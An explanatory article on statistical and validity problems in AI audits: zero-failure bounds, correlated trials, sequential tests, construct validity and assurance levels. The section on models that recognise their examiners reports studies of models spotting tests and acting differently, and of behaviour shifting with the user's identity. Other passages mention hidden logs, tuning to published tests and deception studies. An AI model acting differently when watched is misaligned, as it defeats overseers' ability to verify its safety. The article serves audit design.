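Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of failure in another. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

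(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 49,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 100 |

The first row comes from *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), in which an evaluation method raised no false alarms on 20 components. The method met its safety criterion only because the tolerance, fixed in advance, was as high as 20%. The second row matches a PCAOB example, in which finding no deviations from a company's controls in 60 items may be enough if an accountant can tolerate a 5% deviation rate. An auditor who accepts less confidence needs fewer trials. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), about 45 clean trials are enough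 to show a rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses would still fail 100 times a day if it were used a million times a day.

Smaller tests can miss rare failures. Kaur calculates that a model which gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers in a test of 520 prompts. A developer that saw no harm should therefore also publish the upper limit on the failure rate. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

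Forecasting may help where direct testing would take too long. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad response, then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities. They predicted behaviour for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Their method assumes that the trend in the highest probabilities continues beyond the tested queries, an assumption the zero-failure bound doesn't require.

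### When an agent can try again

The bound applies to single trials, but an AI agent may make many attempts at a task. To test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, evaluators often divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that what an evaluator can conclude from a clean record, one in which the agent never succeeds, depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. In the paper's example, an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and the evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. The 40 failed attempts support this claim for up to 169 attempts in real use if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

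The difference is so large because an agent that has to start again after a failure needs four successes in a row. If it has a 1% chance of passing each milestone and makes 100 attempts, its chance of finishing is about one in a million. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, so its chance is about 1.8%.

Both results assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. The test can't confirm this. An agent that learns from its failures, for example, may be more likely to succeed on its tenth attempt than on its first.

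### Related trials carry less information

Auditors often create a large test by rewording a few scenarios. If the CV tool reveals an applicant's address when asked one version of a question, it will probably also reveal it when asked similar versions, so the trials aren't independent.

The design effect measures how much information this costs. If m is the number of variants per scenario and ρ is the correlation between results within a scenario, then:

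Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 variants per scenario and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. A test with 100 scenarios and 2,000 trials therefore provides about as much information as 300 independent trials (2,000/6.7). If the tool never fails in the test, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%, instead of the 0.15% for 2,000 independent trials. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that represents the correlation directly.

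Adding more variants hardly helps. With 100 variants of each scenario, the auditor would have 10,000 trials but still only about 326 effective ones. She would learn much more by writing new scenarios.

Correlations this high occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 responses to each prompt and found a correlation of 0.258, which reduced 2,400 responses to an effective sample size of 407. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of whether Google's Gemini models flatter users, 8,830 responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones. The published confidence intervals treated all the responses as independent and were therefore about 2.3 times too narrow. The most extreme case is *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation was about 0.9, which gave the benchmark an effective sample size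 of about 130.

Repeated grading by an AI model has the same weakness. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, in one set of tests, ten ratings of one item by the same model carried only as much information as one or two independent ratings.

Sharing prompts can help when the auditor compares two models, because she can compare their answers question by question, and differences in difficulty cancel out. *Who Gets Named* therefore doesn't apply the design effect to comparisons between models. In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and separate the sources of variation.

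The auditor should also state what counted as one trial. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts from its 2023 model Claude 2, and reported that four prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that readers can calculate the share of prompts that led to a bad response, but not the share of responses that were bad, which is closer to what users experience.

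### Many subgroups mean many chances of a false alarm

If an auditor checks a fair tool separately for 20 subgroups, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. New York's hiring audits can have 23 categories.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. If the permitted risk is 5% and there are 20 tests, each test is allowed a risk of 5%/20 = 0.25%. The overall risk is then at most 5%, even if the tests are related.

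This correction makes real failures harder to detect. In the earlier example with 500 pairs and a true gap of 4 points, it lowers the power from 72% to 28%. The auditor could instead treat the uncorrected tests as exploratory and retest only the suspicious subgroups on new CVs, as in the earlier example of the page effect.

An auditor who tests for many kinds of failure needs to correct for this even when she finds none. If she tests for 20 kinds and wants to be 95% confident about all of them at once, the upper limit on each failure rate is about 6/n instead of 3/n. She therefore needs about twice as many trials to reach the same limit. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine and engineering, where people monitor many possible side effects or faults that haven't yet occurred.

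### Testing as the data arrive

The methods so far assume that the auditor fixes the number of trials in advance. To show that a failure rate is below 5%, she could run 59 trials and require no failures, or run 93 and allow one. If she runs 59 and sees one failure, she can't then add 34 more and apply the second rule. That would give a system that fails exactly 5% of the time two chances to pass, raising its probability of passing from just under 5% to about 7.5%.

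An auditor who keeps checking an ordinary significance test as data arrive will eventually reject even a system with nothing wrong, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

Sequential tests let the auditor check the results after every observation and stop whenever she likes. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) treats such an audit as a game. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the system treats two groups differently. If her money grows enough, she concludes that it does.

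For the CV tool, let Y₀ be 1 if the CV with the local name scores above 70 and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y₁ be the same for the CV with the foreign name. Before seeing each pair's results, the auditor chooses a bet λ between −1 and 1. Her money, K, changes according to this rule:

New K = old K × [1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁)]

With λ = 0.5, she multiplies her money by 1.5 if only the local name passes and by 0.5 if only the foreign name passes. If both pass or both fail, her money stays the same. After 11 pairs that favour the local name and two that favour the foreign name, she would have 1.5¹¹ × 0.5² = $21.62.

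For a false-alarm risk of 5%, she rejects the hypothesis that the tool is fair when she reaches 1/0.05 = $20. If the tool is fair, her expected gain on every bet is zero, so by Ville's inequality her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays. She may change λ between pairs. Chugg and colleagues set it with an algorithm that learns from earlier results and so bets more heavily when it finds a consistent difference.

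Small gaps take much longer to detect than large ones. In the worst case, halving the gap multiplies the expected number of observations by about four, or slightly more. The auditor can allow a tolerance, such as 2 points on the tool's 100-point scale, by subtracting it from the difference in each bet. She splits her money between two games, one for each direction of bias, and each game has to multiply its starting money by 40.

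Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with conventional tests on credit, census and insurance data. Repeating a conventional test on each new batch without a correction produced far too many false alarms. With a correction, the conventional test was usually slower than the betting test. When they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, the betting test detected the change. It could miss unfairness that lasts only a short time.

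If the auditor never reaches $20, the tool may still be unfair, because she may have stopped too early or the gap may be small. Pre-registration still makes sense, but she can record the betting rule and the threshold instead of a fixed number of trials.

Zhou and colleagues extend this approach to auditors who choose their next test cases after seeing earlier results. They test the claim that the system performs well enough in every subgroup above a certain size, and the claim that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a subgroup where it doesn't. Rejecting the second claim means that the system has passed this particular audit. Passing is evidence that the system is robust everywhere only if the auditor's strategy would reliably find any weak subgroup. Their method sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations, which is useful when experts have to judge every answer by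 hand.

### A pass as controlled risk

Sequential tests suit systems that auditors monitor after release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes treating such an audit as a search under uncertainty for violations of a stated requirement. A system passes if the auditor can show that its risk on that requirement is under control.

For the CV tool, the criterion might be that the software leaves out a qualification from no more than 1% of CVs. Each month, the auditor could compare 299 randomly chosen CVs with the text the software extracted from them. If she found no omissions, she could report with 95% confidence that the omission rate that month was below 1%, but she would not have tested the tool for bias.

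Vadlamani and colleagues use COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending, to show why the criterion matters. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that it met a different definition of fairness, under which a score has to mean the same thing for each group. An audit could therefore have passed COMPAS under one definition and failed it under the other.

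The vendor's monthly updates also limit how far the auditor can combine her samples. If she pools 25 clean CVs from each of 12 versions, the 300 CVs support a claim about the year's average, but the newest version could be much worse. Testing each version separately gives the tool more chances to pass by luck. A tool with a constant omission rate of 1% would have a 46% chance of at least one clean month in a year, so the vendor shouldn't be able to advertise only its best month.

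The proposal is a research agenda, and Vadlamani and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles. There are no agreed, precise specifications for safety, the correct answer may become known late or never, and users and the system change. In March 2026, NIST described a growing need to monitor AI systems in real use and published a report on the difficulties.

### The audit-risk formula

Financial auditors don't test every company equally hard. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1101*, they do more work where a serious error is more likely. The usual formula is:

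Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that a material error exists and the auditor gives a clean opinion anyway. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls would fail to prevent or catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests would then miss it.

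If the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and puts inherent risk at 0.8 and control risk at 0.5, she can accept a detection risk of up to 0.05/(0.8 × 0.5) = 12.5%. If a failure rate of 1% would be material, she needs 207 trials without a failure, instead of the 299 she would need for a detection risk of 5%. If she has no reason to trust the company's controls, she sets control risk at 1, which lowers the acceptable detection risk to 6.25% and raises the number of trials to 276.

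AS 1101 doesn't require auditors to put numbers on these risks. The appendix to AS 2315 gives a more detailed version of the multiplication but warns that it isn't a complete mathematical formula.

The numbers are even harder to justify for AI. An accountant can draw on long experience of how often similar companies make mistakes with inventory or invoices. An auditor of a new AI agent may have no comparable systems to learn from, and the next update may change the risk. She also needs a clear definition of failure before she can estimate how often it happens.

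Control risk and detection risk may also be related. Suppose the vendor uses a language model to block answers that reveal applicants' addresses, and the auditor uses the same model to look for leaks. The filter misses half of all leaks, and the auditor's check misses 12.5%. If the filter also misses every leak that the auditor misses, she will miss a quarter of the leaks that get past the filter. With an inherent risk of 0.8, the audit risk is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 10%, twice what she intended. She should measure detection risk on failures that have already escaped the company's controls.

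### Why an adversary breaks the sampling assumption

Auditors can use a random sample to predict results for cases that arise in the same way as the sample, but an attacker chooses cases because they cause failures. If the CV tool passes 30,000 randomly chosen requests, an attacker may still find one wording that makes it reveal an address every time, and then use only that wording. Kaur shows that a test with no failures places no upper limit on failures in real use unless the auditor can justify an assumption that connects the test requests to the real ones.

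The company may also be an adversary. Willoughby explains in *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud* that financial auditors are more likely to miss fraud than honest mistakes, because people may forge documents, leave transactions unrecorded or conspire to hide them. An AI company could remove an agent's worst actions from its logs, and no sample of the remaining entries would reveal them. Under AS 2315, an accountant who can't examine a selected item when testing controls should ordinarily count it as a deviation. AI auditors could count missing logs as deviations too, if they have an independent list of what should be there. A model that behaves differently when tested creates a similar problem, even if the company hides nothing.

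To test whether a system can withstand an attacker, the auditor has to search for weaknesses instead of sampling ordinary requests. Kaur suggests judging a search by how much more often it succeeds against unsafe systems than against acceptable ones. If a red-teaming campaign finds a failure in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a clean result is nine times as likely for an acceptable system as for an unsafe one (90% against 10%). If the campaign still finds a failure in 90% of unsafe systems but also in 85% of acceptable ones, a clean result is only 1.5 times as likely for an acceptable system (15% against 10%).

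The auditor can estimate the first rate by running the same campaign on systems that she knows have the weakness. The second is harder, because she would need systems that she knows are acceptable. She also has to count each whole campaign as one trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous answer, has completed one trial, and repeating it properly would mean starting again with a different expert.

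## Whether a metric measures what the audit claims

An auditor can estimate the CV tool's 6-point gap as precisely as she likes by testing more pairs of CVs. But precision won't help her if a gap between matched CVs is a poor measure of fairness. Construct validity is the degree to which a metric captures the property the auditor wants to measure. It is hardest to establish for properties that nobody can observe directly, such as fairness, harmfulness or honesty.

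### From concept to score

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes measurement as a chain with four levels. The first is the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a word. The second is the systematized concept, an explicit definition that refers to observable things. The third is the instrument, such as a classifier or a set of instructions for human raters, and the fourth is the scores it produces.

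Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. An auditor might choose a few groups, such as women and people with disabilities, and define demeaning text by certain patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. Raters then score a model by counting the patterns in its output. If the list of patterns leaves out slurs, the definition is flawed and better raters won't help, but if the raters overlook comparisons to animals, the problem is in the measuring instrument. Wallach and colleagues want to discuss the definition separately from the instrument, partly so that people affected by a system can argue about the definition without having to understand the software.

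For the CV tool, the concept is fairness. The definition is that applicants with the same qualifications should get nearly the same score whatever their names. The instrument is the set of 500 pairs, and the score is 6 points.

A badly defined metric can do harm even if the measurements are accurate. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses software that American health care providers use to choose patients for extra care. The software predicts each patient's future costs, on the assumption that the patients who need the most care also cost the most. But Black patients had cost much less than white patients with similar needs, because they had less access to care, so even software that predicted costs perfectly could pick the wrong patients. Only 18% of the patients that one such system selected were Black.

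Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree and list seven kinds of evidence for it. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the CV tool.

| Kind of validity | Question | For the gap between matched CVs |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A gap that changed direction after a trivial update would be suspicious |
| Content | Does the metric cover the whole concept? | Names can suggest origin, but the test ignores disability |
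| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same thing? | Recruiters should also phone fewer of the foreign-named applicants |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else by accident? | The software may misread accented letters |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts? | Retailers whose tools have larger gaps should hire fewer qualified foreign-named applicants |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers expect of the concept? | Training on biased hiring records should widen the gap |
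| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | The vendor may adjust the tool to pass this one test |

### Two definitions of fairness, two verdicts

In the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, both sides had a defensible definition of fairness, and both could be right. ProPublica's definition was based on error rates, and the developer's was based on how often people labeled high-risk reoffend.

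| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Rearrested within two years | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high-risk and rearrested | 40 | 16 |
| Share of high-risk defendants who were rearrested | 80% | 80% |
| Share of the others, never rearrested, whom the tool had labelled high-risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The label means the same in both groups, so the tool passes under the developer's definition. But a defendant who isn't rearrested is four times as likely to get the label in group A as in the other group, so the tool fails under ProPublica's.

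Better engineering can't remove the conflict as long as the tool makes some false accusations. Let p be the share of a group that is rearrested, v the share of high-risk defendants who are rearrested, and s the share of rearrested defendants whom the tool had labelled high-risk. Then:

False-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

In the example, v and s are both 80% in each group, but p is 50% in group A and 20% in group B, so the false-positive rates must differ. If the tool labeled as high-risk 12 more people in group B who are not rearrested, both false-positive rates would be 20%, but only half of the defendants labeled high-risk in group B would be rearrested.

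Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the dispute is about values, and that conducting it in mathematical terms makes it harder for the people affected to take part. They also point out that COMPAS counts arrests, not crimes. If the police arrest members of group A more readily for the same behaviour, both definitions use distorted data.

The auditor doesn't always have to choose between definitions. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) suggests asking whether the same action is justified under every credible reading of the evidence. If the CV tool fails the paired test and misses more of the suitable applicants with foreign names, the vendor should fix it under either definition. If the two results conflict, the auditor should report both and state who decided which one counts.

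### Weak points in current tests

Many published tests lack a settled definition of what they measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is one example. A model that explains how to pick a lock will score badly if the tester counts any such explanation as harmful, but may score well if she counts only those that would help a burglar.

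Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles the conditions it is meant to inform people about. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks tested systems on complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Tests of AI agents can fail in more ways, because software may write the tasks, play the customer and grade the results. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) collects evidence of problems with all three. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks in one benchmark. On a set of retail tasks, agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Of 55 papers on agent evaluation, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders.

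Caban argues that the losses of valid signal at each stage of a test multiply. If a test keeps 70% of the signal when it sets the tasks, 80% when it simulates the customer and 75% when it grades the answers, it keeps 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% overall. These percentages are illustrative, and Caban calls the model a heuristic. He couldn't put a number on the grading stage for any of the benchmarks he examined. But his model explains why agreement between graders isn't enough. If the simulated customer behaves unlike a real one, the graders may agree perfectly about a conversation that would never happen with a real customer.

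Realistic tests are hardest to run for the most serious risks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies of behaviour such as deception and self-replication. None rated high on external validity, the degree to which results apply outside the experiment. A fully realistic test of the most dangerous behaviour might be irresponsible, since a system that succeeded could cause the harm being tested for. The studies cover systems available up to mid-2025, and the ratings describe the quality of the evidence, not what today's models can do.

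### When the audit software is wrong

Auditors can test a benchmark's validity by editing its questions. A model's score shouldn't change when an edit affects only layout or wording, but it usually should when an edit reverses the meaning. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran this test on five safety benchmarks with two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Their own software kept producing plausible but wrong numbers, and they sorted the causes into five kinds of failure.

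| Failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| The edit never reaches the scorer | On two benchmarks, new labels for the answer options never appeared in the text that the scorer used, so the models looked perfectly stable |
| The software can't read the answers | It recognised only 44% of Qwen's answers on one benchmark and marked the rest wrong |
| The scorer doesn't follow the benchmark's rules | Mistral's score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness but meant that it nearly always preferred the stereotype |
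| The error calculation separates each question from its edited versions | An earlier run on another model gave an estimate of 9.5 with an interval 26.4 wide |
| The metric doesn't suit the benchmark | Swapping demographic groups had no effect on Qwen's score, which could mean that the model was fair or that it was guessing |

The last failure concerns their main metric, which divides a model's response to changes of meaning by its response to changes of layout or wording. A high ratio is a good sign when the answer should change with the meaning, but the metric gives fair models lower scores on a benchmark where they should give the same answer about any group.

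Li and colleagues also introduced a new error when they repaired the scorer. The new version checked only the 50 most likely next words, which usually did not include the two words it needed. When they were missing, it always gave the same default answer, so layout and wording seemed to make no difference. The researchers noticed the error only because they inspected the raw probabilities.

They propose a gate with six checks:

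1. The edits reach the text that the scorer uses, and the software can read at least 95% of the answers.
2. The model's score on the unedited questions is clearly better than guessing.
3. Changes of layout or wording move the score by at least 0.02, because dividing by a smaller number would inflate the ratio.
4. The error calculation keeps each question together with its edited versions.
5. The report states whether a change of meaning should change the answer.
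6. After every repair, someone inspects the scorer's output and adds a test that would catch the old bug.

Of the ten combinations of two models and five benchmarks, three were ineligible because the edits or the metric didn't suit the benchmark, three relied on unvalidated scorers, and two failed a numerical check. The other two were "exploratory". None was "confirmatory", but none could have been, because the last two checks are still only proposals, so the lack of confirmatory results isn't evidence against the benchmarks.

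This is a single case study with 200 questions per benchmark and one random seed. It proves that an audit can go wrong in these ways with no sign of it in the published figures. It can't show how often this happens in other audits, and Li and colleagues don't claim that it can. Other teams' software will have other bugs, and Li and colleagues name five more kinds that they left out because they hadn't encountered them.

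### A model's score and the system's performance

An audit can also measure the right property of the wrong part of an AI system. For their scoping review, Davis and colleagues searched six databases in November 2024, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 about audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. Of these, 87.9% covered the data or inputs, 67.2% the model and 51.7% the environment where people use the system. They had selected documents that went beyond the model, so the share covering the environment is probably lower for AI audits in general.

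Some authors in the sample confused the model with the system. One audit claimed to examine systems for diagnosing melanoma but reported only the model's metrics, such as sensitivity (the share of melanomas it detects). A patient's diagnosis also depends on the quality of the photograph and on whether the doctor trusts the result.

Suppose the CV tool's language model finds 90% of suitable applicants when it gets the full text of their CVs. The software that reads the files drops a column from 20% of CVs, and the model finds only 40% of the suitable applicants in that group. Recruiters phone 80% of the people the tool recommends. The share of suitable applicants who get a call is (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%) × 0.8 = 64%. If applicants from abroad use two-column CVs more often, the system will treat them worse, and a test of the model alone can't detect this.

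A system can also perform better than its model. If recruiters read every CV that the tool rejects, they will find some of the people it missed.

A good score on a general fairness benchmark has the same limitation. According to *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025), static, general-purpose benchmarks often miss real-world disparities, and fairness metrics need to suit the context. Even if the CV tool's vendor truthfully advertised that its language model did well on such a benchmark, the retailer would learn little about whether the tool treats its warehouse applicants fairly.

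### Repeatable answers that measure nothing

Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher whose official effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the metric was probably not measuring it. A metric that gives the same result every time may also fail to measure what it is supposed to.

In *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards*, Kong and Cao (2026) tried to measure redundancy on websites with a protocol called CORA. A second link to the checkout adds clutter, but it is useful if the first link breaks. CORA therefore scores three things separately: how much a page repeats, how much extra work the repetition causes, and how much of the repetition would help if something failed. An AI model looks at the page and proposes the scores.

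Kong and Cao had a small Qwen model rate seven versions of a shop's page, using a prompt with an example answer whose numbers were all 0 or 100. In all 77 runs, the model copied the example's numbers, however repetitive the page was. When they removed the randomness and ran the model twice on each page, the two outputs matched character for character. An auditor who checked only for consistency would have approved these ratings.

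Kong and Cao then removed the numerical example, asked for ratings of low, medium or high, and required the model to cite evidence from the page. Over 42 pages, Qwen ordered versions of a page correctly in only 10% of comparisons, and none of the 358 pieces of evidence it cited met the requirements. A second model, SmolVLM2, never gave a valid answer. Both models still repeated their output exactly on all 42 pages.

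CORA releases scores only if the instrument passes every check. For example, at least 95% of the outputs must have the required form, every comparison must be in the right order, and no single answer may make up 20% or more of the total. Malformed outputs count as failures. Qwen identified the correct target in 26 of 126 runs, or 21%, but leaving out the 47 malformed outputs would have raised the figure to 33%. Kong and Cao withheld both models' scores and kept the raw answers and the list of failed checks.

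Withholding a score is sometimes better than publishing it with a warning, because readers tend to remember the number and forget the warning. But as with an "inadequate access" verdict, a company might prefer a missing score to a bad one, so the auditor should publish the reasons for withholding it.

Kong and Cao tested CORA on constructed pages with two small models and no human raters, so they can't say whether it would measure redundancy properly on real websites. When they tested an earlier version of the release rule on eight sets of outputs with missing or surplus evidence, it wrongly approved all eight.

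### Models that recognise their examiners

Reactivity is a change in behaviour caused by measurement. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by Apollo Research and the MATS research programme. The study used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found that leading models were good at recognising tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass an audit and still cause harm afterwards.

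Models can also react to who is asking. In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet models the same tasks under 280 user identities, including well-known AI researchers, celebrities and ordinary people. The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity.

The average effects were small. With prominent AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard problems. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. Some individuals had a larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points and it treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 percentage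 points less often. In a smaller comparison of 24 models from several companies, 22 were less confident with her than with ordinary users, and 16 of these differences were statistically significant.

Effects of this size would rarely change an audit's verdict, but they could for a system close to a threshold. Zhong and colleagues measured answers to fixed prompts, not performance on tasks with serious consequences. In their pilot, some tasks with clearer right answers showed no effect, so a count of leaked addresses may be less affected than a model's description of itself.

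The auditor can run the same tests from an ordinary account and from one in her own name. Comparing the results measures the effect of her identity, and the ordinary account gives her a result that doesn't depend on it. But a model may identify her from her files or writing style, and it may recognise the test whoever sends it. She can't rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal this, since in the main experiment it mentioned who the user was in fewer than 1% of runs.

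Another countermeasure is to alter the model's internal activity so that it no longer treats the situation as a test. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* that a model is much more likely to comply when it thinks the user is testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thinks the user is testing its limits. Treating test awareness as a single quantity and suppressing both thoughts at once could therefore make the model behave in a way that matches neither the test nor real use.

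Auditors could also study real conversations. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that studying real conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, so an auditor needs tests before release and samples from real use afterwards.

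### Training on the test and reporting only part of it

Jacobs and Wallach note that schools start to "teach to the test" when low scores lead to losing money or staff. AI developers can do the same, sometimes by accident, because published test questions end up in training data. This is more likely when tests reuse old material, and Bean and colleagues found that 38% of benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Memorisation can also be mistaken for another ability. According to Uuk and colleagues, tests of what models know about themselves can't distinguish self-knowledge from memorisation.

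Auditors usually counter this by writing new questions. If the CV tool had a gap of 1 point on CV pairs that the auditor had already published and 6 points on new pairs that she made in the same way, the vendor would probably have adjusted the tool to the published pairs. But new questions can differ in difficulty by chance. The vendor can also record them when the auditor submits them through its service, so she needs another set for the next audit.

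Selective reporting can mislead readers even if every published number is correct. Pre-registration prevents an auditor from choosing her metric after seeing the results, but it doesn't reveal the bugs she fixed during the audit. Li and colleagues therefore want auditors to publish a chronology of every failure, including the wrong number readers would have seen and how much the fix changed it. But the auditor writes this chronology herself, so it can't include bugs she never noticed, and readers can't tell whether she left any out.

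The company may also want to redact parts of the report. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and have the right to publish their findings. Krywko reports that Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The auditor could list every test she ran, give a reason for each redaction and let a regulator read the full text. The public would then have to trust the regulator's judgement about the redactions.

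## How much confidence an audit conclusion carries, and for how long

Readers of a redacted report have to trust the auditor about whatever is missing. How much they should trust her depends on how much she could check and how much the system has changed since the audit.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants offer two degrees of assurance. For reasonable assurance, an auditor gathers enough evidence to be highly confident, but not certain, and states a positive opinion, such as that a company's accounts are free of material misstatement. For limited assurance, she does less work, mainly asking questions and comparing figures, and reports only that she found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong.

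Suppose the vendor of the CV tool claims that the average gap between matched CVs is now below 2 points. An auditor could read the vendor's test results, interview its engineers and give limited assurance that nothing she saw contradicts the claim. For reasonable assurance, she would probably test paired CVs herself and check that she was testing the version the retailer uses. If the vendor had tested the wrong version, an auditor who only read the results could easily miss it.

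Neither term corresponds to a fixed percentage. An auditor who accepts an audit risk of 5% may call her assurance reasonable, but accounting standards leave that to her judgement.

### Four levels for AI developers

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the most advanced developers. They give loose cost estimates with very high uncertainty.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What she does |
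|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, from the outside, with safety filters on or off; written statements by the company; a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous capabilities, does some red-teaming, asks staff who is responsible for what |
| 2: moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some inner workings of the main systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use; the company's internal case that its systems are safe; staff in several departments | Repeats some of the company's own tests, red-teams harder, checks that the model she tests is the one customers use |
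| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The inner workings of all models; training data; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | Monitors models and computing use continuously, reviews major decisions as the company makes them |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering; buildings and staff, at short notice | Verifies the hardware, compares the work of several independent teams, offers rewards to whistleblowers |

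The names of the four levels don't exactly match the accountants' terms, since none of them is "reasonable". Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that level 1 work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

An auditor at level 1 takes most of the company's statements at face value, so she would not find a model that the company had secretly trained without safeguards while selling a well-guarded one. She can detect dangerous capabilities that show up in standard tests, basic safeguard failures, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents, but she will miss capabilities that take skill to draw out. A typical conclusion would be that in three weeks of testing she found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

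At level 2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence she has gathered herself. She can detect careless safety work, cherry-picked test results, and rules that staff don't follow. She might state in her conclusion that she reproduced the company's capability tests and that staff followed the release procedure for this model. But she assumes that the areas she samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving her, so she would find the secret model only by luck.

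An auditor at level 3 compares the company's records of computing use with the training runs it has disclosed, so she would probably find an undisclosed model if training it took a lot of computing power. If the records match, she could conclude that there were no undisclosed runs above an agreed size. She could still miss a smaller run, or fail to notice that the company had tampered with the monitoring.

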